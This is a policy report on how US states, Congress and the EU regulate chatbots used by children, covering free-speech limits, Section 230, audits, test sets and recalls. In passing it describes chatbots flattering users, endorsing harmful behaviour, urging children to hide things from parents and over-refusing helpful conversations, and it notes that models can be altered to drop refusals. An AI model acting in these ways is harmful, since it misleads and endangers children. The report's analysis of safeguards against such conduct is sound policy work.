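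Europe has gone further than the United States on public access. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised toy safety standards, because they form part of EU law. Public.Resource.Org, the American nonprofit that fought ASTM over the same issue, was one of the two groups that brought the case.

The EU's new toy regulation requires manufacturers to consider the risks that digital toys, such as a teddy bear with a built-in chatbot, pose to children's mental health. It entered into force in January 2026 but does not apply to new toys until August 2030. The existing toy rules exclude interactive software for leisure, so they do not cover a chatbot app on a phone.

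The EU's AI Act uses the same presumption, but mainly for AI systems it classes as high-risk. AI in a toy falls into that class if it has a safety function and the toy needs an independent examination. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for AI in such products, to August 2028 at the latest. Most general-purpose and companion chatbots are not high-risk. Their providers must make clear that users are dealing with an AI, and the Act bans systems that exploit children's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. As of late 2026, no harmonised standard covers how a chatbot should talk to a child, so companies cannot gain the presumption by following one.

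## Free speech, platform immunity and federal preemption

The window blind makers who overturned the CPSC's cord rule mostly challenged its evidence, costs and deadlines. A company that objects to a rule on what its chatbot may tell a child can also invoke the First Amendment. If a court treats the chatbot's replies as protected speech, a rule that restricts them because of their content normally faces strict scrutiny. The state must then prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, which it usually fails to do.

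Rules for video games and for children's privacy online both began as voluntary systems. Game ratings stayed voluntary, while privacy rules became law.

### Why video game ratings stayed voluntary

In 1993 US senators held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat* and threatened to set up a federal ratings body if the industry did not act. The industry created the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) the next year. No federal law requires its age ratings, but console makers do, and most large retailers refuse to stock unrated games. The board can also fine a publisher that hides content from it.

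California went further in 2005. It banned the sale or rental of certain violent games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion gave several reasons:

- Games convey ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, so the First Amendment protects them as it protects books. Players' ability to influence the story does not change this.
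- States may keep some sexual material from minors, but they cannot create a similar exception for violence. The country had no tradition of shielding children from violent stories, and many fairy tales are gruesome.
- California's studies showed a correlation between violent games and aggression, not that the games caused it. The effects were small and resembled those of cartoons.
- The law ignored other violent media, yet it also restricted children whose parents had no objection to the games.
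- The voluntary ratings already helped parents control what their children bought, and the remaining gap was too modest to justify the law.

The ratings therefore helped to defeat a mandatory rule, whereas Congress made the voluntary toy standard mandatory. The ratings had become fairly effective by then. When the FTC sent unaccompanied teenagers to buy games rated for ages 17 and over, 85% succeeded in 2000, compared with 20% in 2008. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out in dissent that close to 50% still succeeded at one large chain. AI companies could likewise argue that a law is unnecessary if they can show that their voluntary rules work.

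Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that the law should be struck down, but only because it was too vague. Alito warned against assuming that immersive games affect young people the same way books do. That argument is stronger for a chatbot, which adapts to one child and can present itself as a friend.

### Why children's privacy became law

The FTC surveyed about 1,400 websites in 1998 to see whether self-regulation was protecting privacy. Most of the 212 children's sites in the survey collected personal information from children, but few involved parents:

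| Practice | Share of children's sites |
|---|---|
| Collected personal information from children | 89% |
| Disclosed something about their information practices | 54% |
| Told children to ask a parent before giving information | 23% |
| Said they would notify parents of their practices | 7% |
| Let parents control the collection or use of information | Under 10% |

The FTC published these figures in June, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) that October. COPPA requires an online service to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13, if the service is directed at children or knows that the user is a child. The law is one reason many chatbots set a minimum age of 13. It also gives general-purpose services a reason not to find out their users' ages.

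The spending bill that contained COPPA also contained the similarly named Child Online Protection Act, which would have made it a crime for commercial websites to let minors see sexual material harmful to them. Courts blocked that law, and it never took effect. COPPA survived largely because it regulates what companies do with children's information, not what children may read.

COPPA also includes a safe harbour for companies that follow approved guidelines. An industry group can submit its own guidelines to the FTC, which has 180 days to approve or reject them. The guidelines must protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule, and the group must check its members every year and discipline those that break the guidelines. The ESRB runs one such programme.

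The safe harbour programmes have a mixed record because companies pay the groups that check them. TRUSTe, which ran one, told the public that it recertified companies every year, but the FTC found more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013 in which it had not. Those cases involved its privacy seals in general, not just those for children's sites. In 2021 the FTC removed another operator, Aristotle, from its approved list after warning that it might not be monitoring its members properly. In 2025 the FTC strengthened the rules by requiring the programmes to publish lists of their members and report more to it.

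The survey and the undercover purchases both measured whether voluntary rules worked. Poor results from the survey gave Congress a reason to legislate on privacy, while better results from the purchases gave the Supreme Court a reason to strike down the games law. Surveys of chatbots could likewise strengthen or weaken the case for a law, but even poor results may not persuade a court to uphold one that restricts speech.

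### Whose speech is a chatbot's reply?

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so anyone who claims protection for its replies must show that a rule would restrict a person's or company's speech. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the state's side of this argument in its analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law. It argued that a corporation's advert passes on a message that people chose, whereas a language model composes its reply piece by piece and its developers may not know what it will produce.

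The committee drew support from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court indicated that social media companies' choices about which posts to display can be protected speech, even when algorithms carry them out. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that this protection may weaken as software makes more of the decisions. An algorithm that people have told to remove certain posts carries out their choice, but it is less clear that any person has made an expressive choice when a language model decides which posts are harmful.

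Legal scholars disagree about how far this argument goes. Lawrence Lessig thinks that at some point a machine's speech no longer belongs to its programmers. Cass Sunstein compares restricting AI speech to silencing Frankenstein's monster, which would probably not violate Dr Frankenstein's rights. But he accepts that such restrictions could violate the rights of human beings. The committee quotes an article in which Eugene Volokh and his co-authors say that AI programs have no self to express. The article nevertheless leans towards protecting AI output, mainly because of users' rights to listen and to speak.

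This argument about users is the companies' strongest, because it doesn't depend on treating the chatbot as a speaker. A 16-year-old who asks about sexual orientation or depression has an interest in the answer whether a person or a machine wrote it. The committee questions whether courts will extend children's right to information to text from a machine designed to keep them engaged. The committee's analysis is not neutral, since its chair was an author of the parallel Assembly bill.

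Publishing a behavioural standard could strengthen a company's own free speech claim. Volokh and his co-authors suggest that AI output may convey people's ideas when a small group carefully shapes it to reflect their views. OpenAI could cite its Model Spec as evidence that ChatGPT's tone and values are its own editorial choices. But the same evidence would make it harder for OpenAI to blame a harmful reply on the model's unpredictability.

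Courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. In an early ruling in Megan Garcia's case, Judge Conway did not treat it as speech, but she still allowed Character Technologies to raise its users' free speech rights. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Elon Musk's company xAI later sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces sexualised images of people. A federal judge refused to block the law, finding that the balance of interests strongly favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI's delay of almost three months before suing also counted against it, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), a critical commentary. The ruling is therefore limited evidence about whether AI output is speech. It also involved harm to people shown in images, whereas a rule on flattery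 restricts what a chatbot says to its user.

### What courts have said about online rules for minors

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, passed in 2022, applied to online services that children were likely to use. It required them to assess the risks of new features and plan how to reduce them. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, sued, and a federal judge blocked the whole law in 2023. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the block on the risk assessments but told the judge to reconsider most of the rest. She blocked the whole law again in March 2025, and the state appealed.

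The appeals court objected to the assessments because they required companies to judge whether children might see harmful content and to plan how to stop it. In its view, this made companies act as censors for the state. The court suggested that a duty to assess other kinds of risk might be acceptable. Adam's Law also requires risk assessments, but it defines most of the harms by their effects, such as severe psychological harm, and doesn't refer to harmful content. That should help California defend the law, though a chatbot usually causes psychological harm through what it says.

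The Supreme Court was more favourable to age checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). It voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important government interest and fit that interest reasonably well. It reasoned that the law mainly restricted speech that minors had no right to see, and placed only an incidental burden on adults.

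CHILD USA, a child protection group, argues that the decision supports narrow safeguards for chatbots, such as age assurance and safer default settings. This argument is persuasive for chatbots that produce sexual material but weaker for most other conversations, because minors have a right to receive most non-sexual speech. An age check for a homework chatbot also burdens many adults who only want material that a state could not lawfully keep from children.

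Some courts have nevertheless allowed age rules for more than pornography. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states including Ohio and Tennessee, ruled for Ohio in a case over its social media restrictions for minors. Techdirt's *netchoice* criticises the ruling as a product of moral panic and links it to *Paxton*. In August the same court's *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti* (2026) considered a Tennessee law that requires social media companies to check ages and get parents' consent for minors' accounts. It rejected a lower court's view that NetChoice had shown no irreparable harm. Under that ruling, companies need not wait until a law has silenced someone before asking a court to block it.

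Time limits have fared worse in court. Virginia's law set a default limit of one hour a day on social media for users under 16. A judge blocked its enforcement in February 2026, less than two months after it took effect, finding that NetChoice was likely to win its free speech claim. The order is preliminary (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). California can defend the two-hour default in Adam's Law by arguing that limiting a conversation with software is different from cutting a teenager off from other people's posts. The companies will reply that both limits restrict access to lawful speech.

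### Which clauses are most exposed

If courts treat chatbot replies as speech, some clauses in the state laws will be much easier to defend than others. These ratings are rough:

| Clause | Legal risk | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all flattery | High | *Brown* |
| Ban fictional characters from claiming emotions | High | *Brown* |
| Ban romantic conversation that is not sexual | High | *Brown* |
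| Set a daily time limit | High | The Virginia case |
| Ban encouragement of self-harm | Medium | Minnesota's ruling on assisted suicide |
| Require risk assessments and audits | Medium to low | The design code case |
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Low | Rules on factual disclosures in advertising |
| Limit the sale and use of children's data | Low | COPPA |

New York's ban on flattery restricts ordinary, lawful speech. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a technology think tank, argues that one user may find a "please" polite and another may find it sycophantic. The June draft of California's bill had a narrower definition, covering replies that validated a user's wishes mainly to keep them engaged, and did so enough to be likely to undermine their ability to make decisions. California borrowed part of this definition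 from its law on "dark patterns", deceptive designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. A court could more easily see such a rule as consumer protection.

The evidence on flattery is mixed. Cheng and colleagues (2026), whom the Assembly committee cites, found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. Even one such exchange made participants less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. This result is experimental, so it addresses Scalia's complaint about correlation, but the study measured attitudes, not injuries to children. ITIF cites the same research for its finding that users prefer flattering models. That preference gives companies a reason to keep the feature but doesn't show that it is safe.

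A ban on claiming emotions is easier to defend when it prevents deception. A company has little right to mislead customers about its product, so a state can probably stop a chatbot from convincing a child that it is a real person who misses them. New York's rule also covers fictional characters, where it is harder to defend, because a child who asks for a story about a sad robot is not being deceived when the robot says it is sad.

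Even rules on self-harm carry some First Amendment risk. The committee argues that its bill mainly covers conduct that would make an adult liable if they did it to a child. But in 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down the parts of a criminal law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, while upholding the ban on assisting it. That case involved adults, and states have a stronger interest in protecting children. California's wording is safest from challenge when it is applied to a chatbot that gives a child practical help with self-harm.

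Under *Brown*, the laws could also be challenged for what they leave out. California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes characters in video games, so a game character might express love to a 14-year-old in words that a companion app must avoid. The state may have good reasons for the exception, such as the narrower range of conversation in games, but it would have to explain them.

Disclosure rules are legally safest when they require facts, such as a notice that a chatbot is an AI. SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, which is closer to an opinion. NetChoice is challenging California's mandatory mental health warnings on social media, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. On 13 November it sued New York over similar labels, according to Foster (2026), *NetChoice Sues New York*. A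 court has already blocked a comparable Colorado measure, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

An audit is legally safer when it checks facts, such as whether an operator sent the crisis referrals its policy requires. The legal risk is higher if the state makes the auditor or operator give an opinion on whether lawful conversations are good for children.

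### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from many claims over material that other people provide. If a user posts a defamatory comment on a forum, for example, the victim can usually sue the user but not the forum. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, so it could limit the new chatbot laws as well as private lawsuits.

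The protection does not cover material a service helps to create. The law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. Chatbot companies can argue that a model draws on text other people wrote and responds to a user's prompt. Courts have protected search engines that automatically display extracts from other websites, and a chatbot that quotes a web page word for word does something similar.

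The argument is weaker when the model composes a new reply. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. These views do not bind courts, but they fit the law's phrase "in whole or in part".

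Apps like Character.AI are harder to classify because their users create many of the characters. Suppose a user writes a description of a jealous boyfriend, and the company's model, playing that character, generates a message telling a 13-year-old to stop seeing her friends. The company could reasonably claim protection for hosting the description, but it has a much weaker claim for what its model added.

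A company may also find it hard to use both defences, because it would have to argue that the chatbot's replies express its own choices to claim free speech, but that they are someone else's information to claim Section 230 protection. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them from a suit over a ten-year-old's death. Chatbot companies can partly avoid the problem by relying on their users' right to receive information instead of their own right to speak.

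Meta, TikTok and Google argue that both the First Amendment and Section 230 bar California's new social media law, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. The law restricts features such as personalised feeds for users under 16. A win for the platforms would help chatbot companies less than it might appear, because a feed mostly displays other people's posts.

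### Can the federal government override the state laws?

Companies that operate nationwide face a growing number of state rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states that year. Congress can replace state rules with a single federal rule through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 a proposal to block most state AI regulation for ten years failed when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

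President Trump then tried to limit state laws through an executive order in December 2025. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and officials to consider withholding some broadband funding from states with burdensome rules. It also asked for a proposed federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws but not those on child safety. The order does not clearly extend that exception to the lawsuits or funding conditions. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a court to block it.

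Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that by June 2026 the White House was offering Congress a trade. Congress would block state AI laws and in return get federal age verification, the Kids Online Safety Act and a law on digital replicas of people. The effect on the California and New York laws would depend on the deal's wording, since each regulates AI in order to protect children. An exemption for "child safety" might preserve all of a state's chatbot law, or only the parts that apply to minors.

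The House has passed a bill, the KIDS Act, that would leave stricter state laws in place. The vote was 267 to 117 on 29 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The bill would require online platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms and to offer parental controls, including for chatbots. An earlier version would have overridden more state law, but a compromise made the federal rules a minimum. Federal product standards, by contrast, usually override stricter state rules.

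Some critics think the KIDS Act is too weak, and others think it goes too far. Several senators want a "duty of care", which would require platforms to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, fears that the House bill would help companies defend themselves in lawsuits over harm to children. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, says the government may punish people who misuse a service but may not redesign the service itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation expects platforms to check everyone's age to avoid liability.

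The Senate has several proposals of its own. ITIF describes most of the following bills, and Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) covers the SAFE KIDS Act:

| Senate bill | Main approach |
|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Verify ages and ban AI companions for minors |
| CHATBOT Act | Require family accounts for children under 13, with limits on time and memory |
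| CHAT Act 2.0 | Set different duties for different kinds of chatbot; rely on users' stated ages |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Create a federal framework for safety, privacy and parental control |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Ban advertising in chatbots |

The GUARD Act won unanimous approval from a Senate committee in April 2026, but it faces a serious free speech problem because it would bar minors from using AI companions. The CHATBOT Act avoids part of that problem by leaving more decisions to parents. It would also have companies keep logs of children's conversations, which ITIF warns could endanger a child whose parents are hostile or abusive.

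Another Senate committee later advanced four child safety proposals, including measures on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Some senators called the House package "toothless". The two chambers would have to agree on one text, including how it affects state law, before any of these proposals could take effect.

Some senators hope to pass online safety measures as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that the Senate version would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms that knowingly or recklessly helped it happen. A separate bill would stop companies from forcing claims over online harm to minors into private arbitration. Arbitration could also keep claims against chatbot companies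 out of open court, so other families and legislators would not see the evidence that a trial can reveal.

No one appears to have sued to block Adam's Law or New York's chatbot law, S9051B, by early December 2026. Lawsuits may still come, because industry groups often sue shortly before a law takes effect. Meta, TikTok and Google challenged California's social media law about two months before its January start date (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). NetChoice also sued New York in November over its SAFE for Kids Act, another social media law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). S9051B is likely to be challenged before Adam's Law, because it takes effect six months before most of the duties in Adam's Law and its stricter wording makes it easier to challenge.

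## What would make a behavioural standard enforceable

A chatbot law that survives in court can still fail if nobody can show that a company broke it. Product law deals with this through seven parts that support one another. California and New York have versions of most of them for chatbots, but several are weak:

| Part | Children's products | Chatbots in California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty that points to the standard | The CPSIA names F963 | Both laws set their own rules and name no published standard |
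| A requirement precise enough to fail | The small-parts cylinder; the crib shake test | New York bans some kinds of reply outright; California requires "reasonable measures" |
| A fixed version | A dated edition of the standard; a tracking label on the product | California requires a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification" |
| An independent tester | A laboratory that the CPSC accepts | California requires an auditor, who need not test the chatbot |
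| Incident reports | Companies must tell the CPSC about dangerous products | Both states will take complaints from the public |
| A penalty or recall | Fines; repair, replacement or refund | Fines and court orders |
| A procedure for updates | New editions become binding unless the CPSC objects | New York's attorney general can add companionship features; California must amend its law |

### Versions, testers and incident reports

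A crib's tracking label identifies its batch. A similar record for a chatbot would have to cover the trained model and the operator's instructions, filters and memory settings, because the chatbot's behaviour depends on all of them. The operator could number each combination and store the number with every conversation. If a child came to harm, an investigator could then tell whether the child had used the version that passed the test.

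California defines a substantial modification as an update that "materially changes" how the chatbot functions or performs. The operator is the first to judge whether an update is material. A one-line change to a chatbot's instructions may seem trivial to an engineer but still alter how the chatbot talks to children.

California's rules on auditors have a gap. Adam's Law has two versions of its audit section, and the shorter one should apply because the state also enacted the AI auditor law described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The shorter version omits several safeguards, including the ban on paying an auditor according to the result and the requirement that the lead auditor sign under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 has its own independence rules, but they apply only to registered auditors, and registration doesn't become compulsory until January 2029. The first audits are due by 1 January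 2029, so an operator that finishes early may be able to use an auditor whom those rules do not yet bind.

AB 1405 also became weaker as it went through the legislature. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars this only while the audit is under way.

California's SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January, could provide outside testers. According to the California State Senate, it sets up a voluntary framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, so chatbot companies don't have to use them.

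Incident reporting is the weakest of the seven parts. From July 2027, operators in California must give outsiders a way to report child safety problems to them, and the attorney general must open a separate channel for complaints by January 2028. But Adam's Law does not require operators to tell the state when they know their chatbots have caused a child's death or serious self-harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June draft would at least have let people who used an operator's reporting system see other people's reports, but the final Act does not.

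SB 243 also requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts are hard to interpret, since a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the chatbot had become better at detecting it.

### A worked example: secrets from parents

A legal rule against encouraging children to keep secrets from their parents would be too broad, even though most people would accept it as a norm. It would stop a chatbot from helping a girl plan a surprise party for her father. The secrecy clauses in California and New York are narrower and mainly concern hiding the use of the chatbot. A chatbot that told a 12-year-old to hide a meeting with a stranger might not break either clause, though it would probably break the separate rules against discouraging children from seeking adult help.

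A regulator could turn the norm into a rule like this one, in which the numbers are only illustrative:

- **Definition.** A chatbot encourages secrecy if it urges or instructs a child to hide from a parent either the use of the chatbot or something that puts the child in danger, or praises the child for doing so. "Let's keep this between us" is a breach. So are instructions for deleting a chat before a parent sees it.
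- **Scope.** The rule covers every user whom the operator knows or estimates to be under 18, in text and voice. It applies to a fictional character talking to the child, but not to a story in which one character keeps a secret from another.
- **Test set.** An outside tester writes 500 scenarios and keeps them confidential. In 300 of them, the child gives the chatbot an opening, for example by saying that her mother wants to delete the app. In 100, the child describes abuse at home. In the other 100, the child has an ordinary reason for privacy, such as the party, or a 16-year-old's questions about sexual orientation. Some conversations in each group are long.
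- **Pass threshold.** The chatbot must not encourage secrecy in any of the 300 conversations, which would rule out a failure rate above about 1% in similar ones. In the abuse scenarios, it must never send the child to the suspected abuser, and must suggest a safe adult or a helpline at least 95 times. In the privacy scenarios, it must help at least 95 times without pressing the child to tell a parent.
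- **Exceptions.** If a child says that a parent is hurting them, the chatbot may suggest telling someone else and explain how to do so safely. The child's statement is enough, because a chatbot cannot investigate it.
- **Evidence.** The operator keeps the version record, the test conversations, the grades and any complaints for as long as the version is in use and five years afterwards. (Adam's Law sets the same period for audit documents.)
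- **Remedy.** The operator may not offer a version that fails to minors. If the fault appears after release, it has 72 hours to correct the chatbot or withdraw it from minors. It must also tell the attorney general, and pays a penalty for each child affected.

The three groups of scenarios make the test harder to game. A chatbot that always answered "tell your parents" would pass the first group and fail the other two. The tester would also have to limit retries. A chatbot that encourages secrecy in 1% of such conversations has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a breach. If it can take the test ten times, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%.

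The exception for abuse is essential. Adam's Law allows a chatbot to give a child suitable information about abuse, neglect or bullying. It also excuses the operator from alerting a parent to a suicide threat if the alert could put the child at risk of serious harm. New York's secrecy clause has no such exception. A chatbot that advised a girl to clear her screen before an abusive father came home might break the clause, even though a human helpline might give her the same advice.

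Even a rule this detailed requires some judgement. "It's up to you whether you tell your mum" may be respectful to a 17-year-old and a harmful nudge to a nine-year-old. Two people could grade each doubtful reply, with a third to settle disagreements, but another panel might still decide differently. The regulator also has to defend the 1% and 95% thresholds, which are choices about how much failure to tolerate. The small-parts cylinder required judgement too, but mostly once, when people chose its size, whereas chatbot graders would have to use judgement in every test.

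### What a company gains by complying

A regulator with such a rule still has to decide what legal protection a company gets for meeting it. Three American texts differ on this.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a bill on companion chatbots, proposed to let the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy write standards for limiting users' emotional attachment and reducing mental and physical risks. An operator that met them would have a safe harbour from liability for violating the bill, though people could still sue under other laws. The operator would have to prove that it qualified by "clear and convincing evidence", which is more than civil cases usually require.

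The protection in that draft covers more than the standards do. Meeting a standard on emotional attachment could excuse an operator for selling a child's data, which the bill also forbids. Another clause protects operators from liability under the bill's special rules for minors if they use an approved age check. The drafters presumably wanted to excuse honest mistakes about age, but the clause as written would also protect an operator that correctly identified a user as a child and then let its chatbot encourage self-harm.

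**A minimum with no defence.** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model bill for states to adopt. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act*, a chatbot that minors are likely to use must pass a test before release. The test covers mental health, physical harm, data practices, age-appropriate design and financial exploitation. It works as follows:

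1. A state agency writes the evaluation standards within 180 days and reviews them at least once a year.
2. The agency assigns an evaluator from a list of at least five. The operator cannot choose its own, and the same evaluator can serve it for no more than two cycles in a row.
3. Operators pay fees into a state fund according to their size, and the fund pays the evaluator.
4. The evaluator tests the chatbot with simulated children of different ages, in long conversations as well as short ones, and tries to get around its protections.
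5. The agency publishes the report. Any substantive change to the model, filters, policies or data practices requires a new evaluation, and so does the passing of a year.

Passing the test would not protect the company from lawsuits. The company would be liable for any injury its chatbot caused, even if it had taken all reasonable care and no safer design existed.

Adam's Law combines broad duties to reduce harm with audits of the operator's policies. Operators that comply with it must still meet their duties under other laws. The June draft would also have required the attorney general to write rules on how auditors assess compliance, but the final Act leaves that out.

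The designs have different weaknesses:

| | Utah's safe harbour | The model bill's minimum | California's audited duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The office may write standards but has no deadline | Needs a full set of standards within 180 days | Duties start in July 2027; first audits are due by 2029 |
| Capture by industry | Companies gain a lot from lobbying for an easy standard | The state assigns and pays the tester | The operator writes the policies and hires the auditor |
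| Innovation | Offers certainty; a company may use other methods at its own risk | Every substantive change needs a new evaluation | Leaves methods to the operator |
| Gaming | Meet the standard and ignore harms it omits | Train for the test | Write easy policies and follow them |

The model bill's timetable looks unrealistic, because the CPSC's first standards took far longer and covered much simpler products. The bill also gives operators of existing chatbots only three months to submit to evaluation, so some could be tested before the agency has written the standards.

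Keeping companies out of the drafting reduces the risk of capture but doesn't make a rule easier to test. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, praised New York's bill for being written by lawmakers, the attorney general and advocates, "not by the industry it regulates". The bill bans all flattery without defining it, and engineers might have pointed out how hard that would be to test.

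Of the three, the model bill is closest to toy law, which requires a product to pass a test before sale and still lets injured families sue. Riegel's pyjamas passed the federal test even though they were flammable, which shows why a pass should not be a complete defence. But holding companies liable for every injury, however careful they were, goes further than most could plan for, especially when a court may have trouble deciding what a chatbot caused.

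A narrower version of Utah's idea could fit within that system. A chatbot that passed the secrecy test could be presumed to comply with the secrecy rule until evidence showed it broke the rule in use. This would give companies a reason to submit to testing, but a pass would not protect them against claims over unrelated harms. Audits would still be useful for hazards that testers cannot yet measure, such as emotional dependence.

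### Objections from industry

ITIF, the technology think tank, argues that vague duties to prevent harm lead to expensive lawsuits and make companies too cautious. A company might block conversations about mental health, eating disorders or sexuality that would have helped a teenager. This objection is strong against a general duty alone but weaker against a rule with a test set, because testers can fail a chatbot for refusing harmless requests, as they would in the privacy scenarios above.

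ITIF also cites Anthropic's finding that only 9% of its chatbot's answers are sycophantic, as evidence that a ban would cover too much technology. The figure supports ITIF's doubts about New York's law for another reason. If each reply independently had a 9% chance of being sycophantic, about 85% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one sycophantic reply, so an operator could hardly avoid breaking a rule that applies "at any point" in a conversation. But the figure also suggests that many children would encounter sycophancy, so a rule against its more harmful forms would have something to prevent.

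ITIF instead wants industry coalitions to agree on baseline standards, such as how a chatbot should respond to self-harm. Committees could probably write good standards, since engineers know how the systems fail. The history of safety standards for cribs and window blinds suggests the committees would work faster if a regulator could impose its own rule.

ITIF would also leave more to parents, who could set a "child flag" once on a device and then adjust limits to suit their child. This allows for differences between families, and California's age signal already works in a similar way. But parental controls do little for children whose parents never set them up, and they can harm children who are in danger from a parent.

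Small developers object mainly to cost. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told the California committee that the bill would burden them disproportionately. A fixed cost is harder on a company with few customers, as with laboratory tests for toys. Under the model bill, a small company might also have to pay for another evaluation after every significant update.

Several measures would reduce the cost without exempting small companies from the rules. California allows one risk assessment or audit to cover a set of comparable chatbots, and accepts work done for another state's law if the scope is similar. The model bill scales its fees to company size. A regulator could also let a startup rely on test results for the AI model it buys and test only its own changes, though the startup would still need to run the most important tests on the finished product.

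A broad exemption for small companies is harder to justify, because a small company can have a dangerous chatbot and many young users. Nobody knows how many operators the exemption would cover. The legislature's fiscal analysis of the bill gives one estimate of more than 100 companion apps worldwide, with new ones appearing constantly.

### Recalling a model

An operator that runs a chatbot on servers it controls can recall it for every user at once, which no manufacturer of cribs or dressers can do. A recall order could require the operator to withdraw the faulty version from minors, restore the last version that passed testing, and keep a copy of the faulty one for investigators. The older version may also have faults, so the tester should check it again before minors use it.

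New York's remedies are severe but do not quite amount to a recall procedure. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lets the attorney general seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. That remedy would not cover a chatbot that was trained on lawful data but urged children to keep secrets. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop the violation, and the Associated Press reports that penalties could include shutting the chatbot down. Destroying a model too soon could also destroy evidence of what it did.

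Many apps run on another company's model, so a recall has to reach them too. The model bill would require developers to give operators the documents and tools they need to protect children. Neither state's law requires a developer that discovers a dangerous fault to warn the companies using its model.

### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run the model. The developer cannot recall those copies, and if it publishes a corrected version, nobody has to switch. Old cribs also remain in basements, but people can copy a model without limit and modify it so that it no longer refuses requests, as KIDBench did with the model it used to simulate a child.

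These models cannot be recalled, so testing them before release matters more than it does for hosted models. But testing the original reveals little about a copy altered to remove its safeguards, so whoever offers that copy to children has to be responsible for testing it.

California and New York largely follow that approach. Both laws apply to whoever provides the chatbot to users, so a company that builds a companion app on a downloaded model must follow the same rules as one that trains its own. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) would also have let injured people sue developers, but the final law covers operators and the individuals who control their compliance.

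The rules work poorly when a teenager downloads a model and runs it on a home computer, because there may be no operator to check the user's age, receive complaints or alert a parent. The Future of Life Institute's bill comes closest to covering this case. It defines a developer to include anyone who trains, distributes or substantially modifies a chatbot or its underlying model, and its liability rule also applies to companies that never dealt directly with the user. A court would still have to decide whether a heavily altered copy counted as the original developer's chatbot.

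Holding the original developer liable for everything that others do with its model would discourage open releases. That would also harm child safety, because small developers and researchers use open models, including the classifiers that filter what teenagers see. A fairer division would hold the original developer responsible for testing what it releases and publishing known faults, and each later distributor responsible for its own changes. Teenagers at home would still be largely unprotected.

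### Operators outside the state

A chatbot company can serve a child in New York without having an office there. New York's law covers people "within or outside the state" if any part of the conduct happens in New York, and California's applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. New York also lets a court make affiliated companies pay if they arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability unreasonably, which would help against a company that puts its app in a subsidiary with no money.

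Winning a case is easier than collecting the penalty if the operator has no assets in the United States. Product law has the same difficulty with foreign manufacturers, but customs officers can stop an unsafe crib at the border. Chatbots don't pass through customs, but a state could put pressure on the American companies that an operator depends on, such as app stores, payment processors and hosting companies. Neither Adam's Law nor S9051B requires those companies to drop a chatbot that breaks the rules.

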